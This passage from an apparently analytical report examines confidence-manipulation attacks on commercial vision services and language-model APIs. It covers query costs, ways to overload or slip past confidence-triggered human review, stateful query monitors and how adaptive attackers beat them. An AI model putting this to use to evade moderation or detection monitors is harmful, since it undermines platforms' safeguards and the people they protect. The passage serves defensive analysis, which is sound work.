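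| Cloud Vision, labels | Detected labels with scores from 0 to 1 | Score queries, detected labels only |
| Cloud Vision, SafeSearch | One of five levels per category | Heavily rounded scores |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Text | Text only |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Text; logprobs not ruled out with reasoning off | Text only, or score queries on words |
| Gemini 3.X | Text | Text only |
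| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible route | Text | Text only |

Withholding token probabilities also affects honest users. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who lost them after switching to GPT-5 mini asked for other ways to score confidence. The main alternatives are to ask the model how sure it is or to compare repeated answers, and attackers can do both.

Text-only attackers now face more noise than in the published experiments, many of which set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable replies. OpenAI no longer offers the temperature setting when reasoning is on, and on the compatible route Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1. If a model's stated confidence varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, an attacker would need about eight replies to each of the two wordings to distinguish a real drop of 5 points from chance (calculated here, for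 a difference of two standard errors).

### What the queries cost

In Obadinma and colleagues' experiments, the underconfidence attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet used an average of 74 score queries per image and could try up to 1,000 changes. Attacking 1,000 images would therefore take about 74,000 queries, or a million if every image reached the cap.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection in September 2025 at $1.50 per 1,000 images, with the first 1,000 each month free. By default, each project can send 1,800 label detection images a minute. The 74,000 queries would cost $109.50 and take 41 minutes. A million would cost $1,498.50 and take just over nine hours.

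AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed a lower price in July 2026, $0.001 per image for the first million images each month. The table is calculated from these prices and adds two other query counts from earlier sections.

| Attack on 1,000 images | Queries per image | Cloud Vision price | Cloud Vision time | Rekognition price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, at most | 16 | $22.50 | 9 minutes | $16 |
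| Underconfidence, CIFAR-100 average | 74 | $109.50 | 41 minutes | $74 |
| Underconfidence, at the cap | 1,000 | $1,498.50 | 9.3 hours | $1,000 |
| One useful gradient from random directions | 12,544 | about $15,000 | 4.8 days | about $8,700 |

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* gives default limits between 5 and 100 requests a second for the main image operations, depending on the region and the operation. At those rates, the 74,000 queries could take from 12 minutes to about four hours, and a million could take from under three hours to more than two days. New AWS customers receive up to $200 in credits, which would more than cover the $74.

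These figures are the price of the queries, not of a successful attack on either service. The 74-query average comes from a network that assigned each picture to one of 100 classes and returned unrounded probabilities, whereas a commercial labelling service can return several labels for the same photograph, such as "dog", "grass" and "park". The average also depends heavily on the model and the images. On Caltech-101, the same attack needed at least about 470 queries per image once unfinished attacks are included, which would raise the Rekognition bill from $74 to at least $470.

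Still, the prices are too low to deter anyone who expects to gain more than a dollar or two per image. The rate limits aren't designed to stop attackers either. Google describes its quotas as a way to share capacity fairly and reduce spikes in use, and both companies let customers apply for higher limits.

### Human review triggered by confidence

AWS also sells a review system that uses Rekognition's scores. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* explains that a customer can have an image sent to human reviewers whenever a moderation label's confidence falls within a chosen range.

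Suppose a website deletes images that score above 80 for a banned category, sends those between 40 and 80 to reviewers and publishes the rest. An attacker who wants to overload the reviewers has to raise the scores of harmless images from, say, 20 to just over 40. Publishing a banned image that scores 60 requires lowering its score below 40.

People who upload images to the site would normally see only whether an image appears, perhaps after a delay that reveals it was reviewed. That is close to an answer-or-abstain signal. But the site rents its model from a public service, so an uploader could open an account with the same service and see the scores directly. A company that builds on a public model therefore gets little protection from hiding the confidence scores from its own users.

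### Watching for near-identical queries

A query search produces an unusual stream of traffic. Square Attack, for example, may send hundreds of versions of one image that differ by a few coloured squares, while most customers send different images. A stateful monitor stores past queries and checks whether new ones look like variations on them. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, examine three recent monitors:

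- AdvQDet converts each image into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar images similar numbers. If a new image is too close to a stored one, the monitor flags it and returns the stored image's prediction.
- Query Provenance Analysis links similar queries into graphs. A classifier then decides from the structure of a graph whether the queries belong to an attack, and the system rejects those that do.
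- GWAD looks at what changed from each query to the next. It measures how similar successive changes are and looks for patterns typical of known attacks. Its designers found that a history of 256 queries worked best.

In published results, detection takes few queries. AdvQDet reports a first detection after 3 queries, and Query Provenance Analysis reports one after an average of 17.8 queries for Square Attack on ImageNet. Storage is also manageable, since AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users, or roughly one kilobyte per query.

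The designers of all three monitors reported that an advanced attack built to avoid detection never succeeded. Adaptive attackers have since defeated monitors of this kind. Ali and colleagues found that adding random cropping and resizing of the inputs reduced attack success rates by up to 26.5%.

Less is known about false alarms. GWAD and Query Provenance Analysis report low rates, but AdvQDet doesn't report a rate, and its response to an alarm makes mistakes harmful. If two X-rays of one patient look alike, it could return the first one's result for the second. On a service with 10 million honest queries a day, even a rate of one in a thousand would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

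Ali and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the label, so their results don't directly cover label-preserving attacks on confidence. The comparisons that follow are inferences from how the monitors work and from separate experiments. A monitor that compares images should detect the calibration attack at least as quickly as it detects Square Attack, because the calibration attack leaves out the initial stripes and its queries stay closer to the original. GWAD might do worse, because its designers did not test it thoroughly on attacks outside its training data.

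Attacks on confidence can do harm before they finish, so even early detection may come too late. Lowering the CIFAR-100 ResNet's confidence from 90% to 80% took an average of 8.5 queries, about half the 17.8 that Query Provenance Analysis needed for its first detection. ACE typically sends only two queries per image.

For language models, similar queries are a poor sign of an attack. A user may measure uncertainty by comparing ten answers to the same prompt. Claude's OpenAI-compatible route returns only one answer per request, so this takes ten identical requests. A monitor that flagged repeated prompts would flag users who are checking the model's reliability, and there may be more of them now that several models no longer provide token probabilities.

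### Field tests and incidents

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image service, and made it label a photograph of skiers as a dog. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also reported a test on this service. The scores it returned were informative enough to guide both attacks. Both aimed to change the label, and neither tried to change the confidence while keeping the label. Google can replace the model behind the service at any time, so these results are evidence only about the service as it was then.

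Public incident reports would be a poor guide to how often attackers manipulate confidence. A company usually discovers an attack because something visible goes wrong, but a label-preserving attack leaves accuracy unchanged. An underconfidence attack would lengthen the queue for human review, which staff could easily attribute to a run of difficult images. Managers might welcome the shorter queue caused by an overconfidence attack as an improvement.

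Random checks would provide better evidence. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* describes an option that sends a fixed percentage of all results to reviewers, whatever their confidence, so an attacker can't avoid review by changing the score. If 1% of a system's high-confidence answers are normally wrong, a random sample of 200 of them should contain about two mistakes. An attack that raised the error rate to 5% would increase that to about ten, enough for an owner to notice. But random checks would probably miss an attack on a single image, such as one woman's mammogram.
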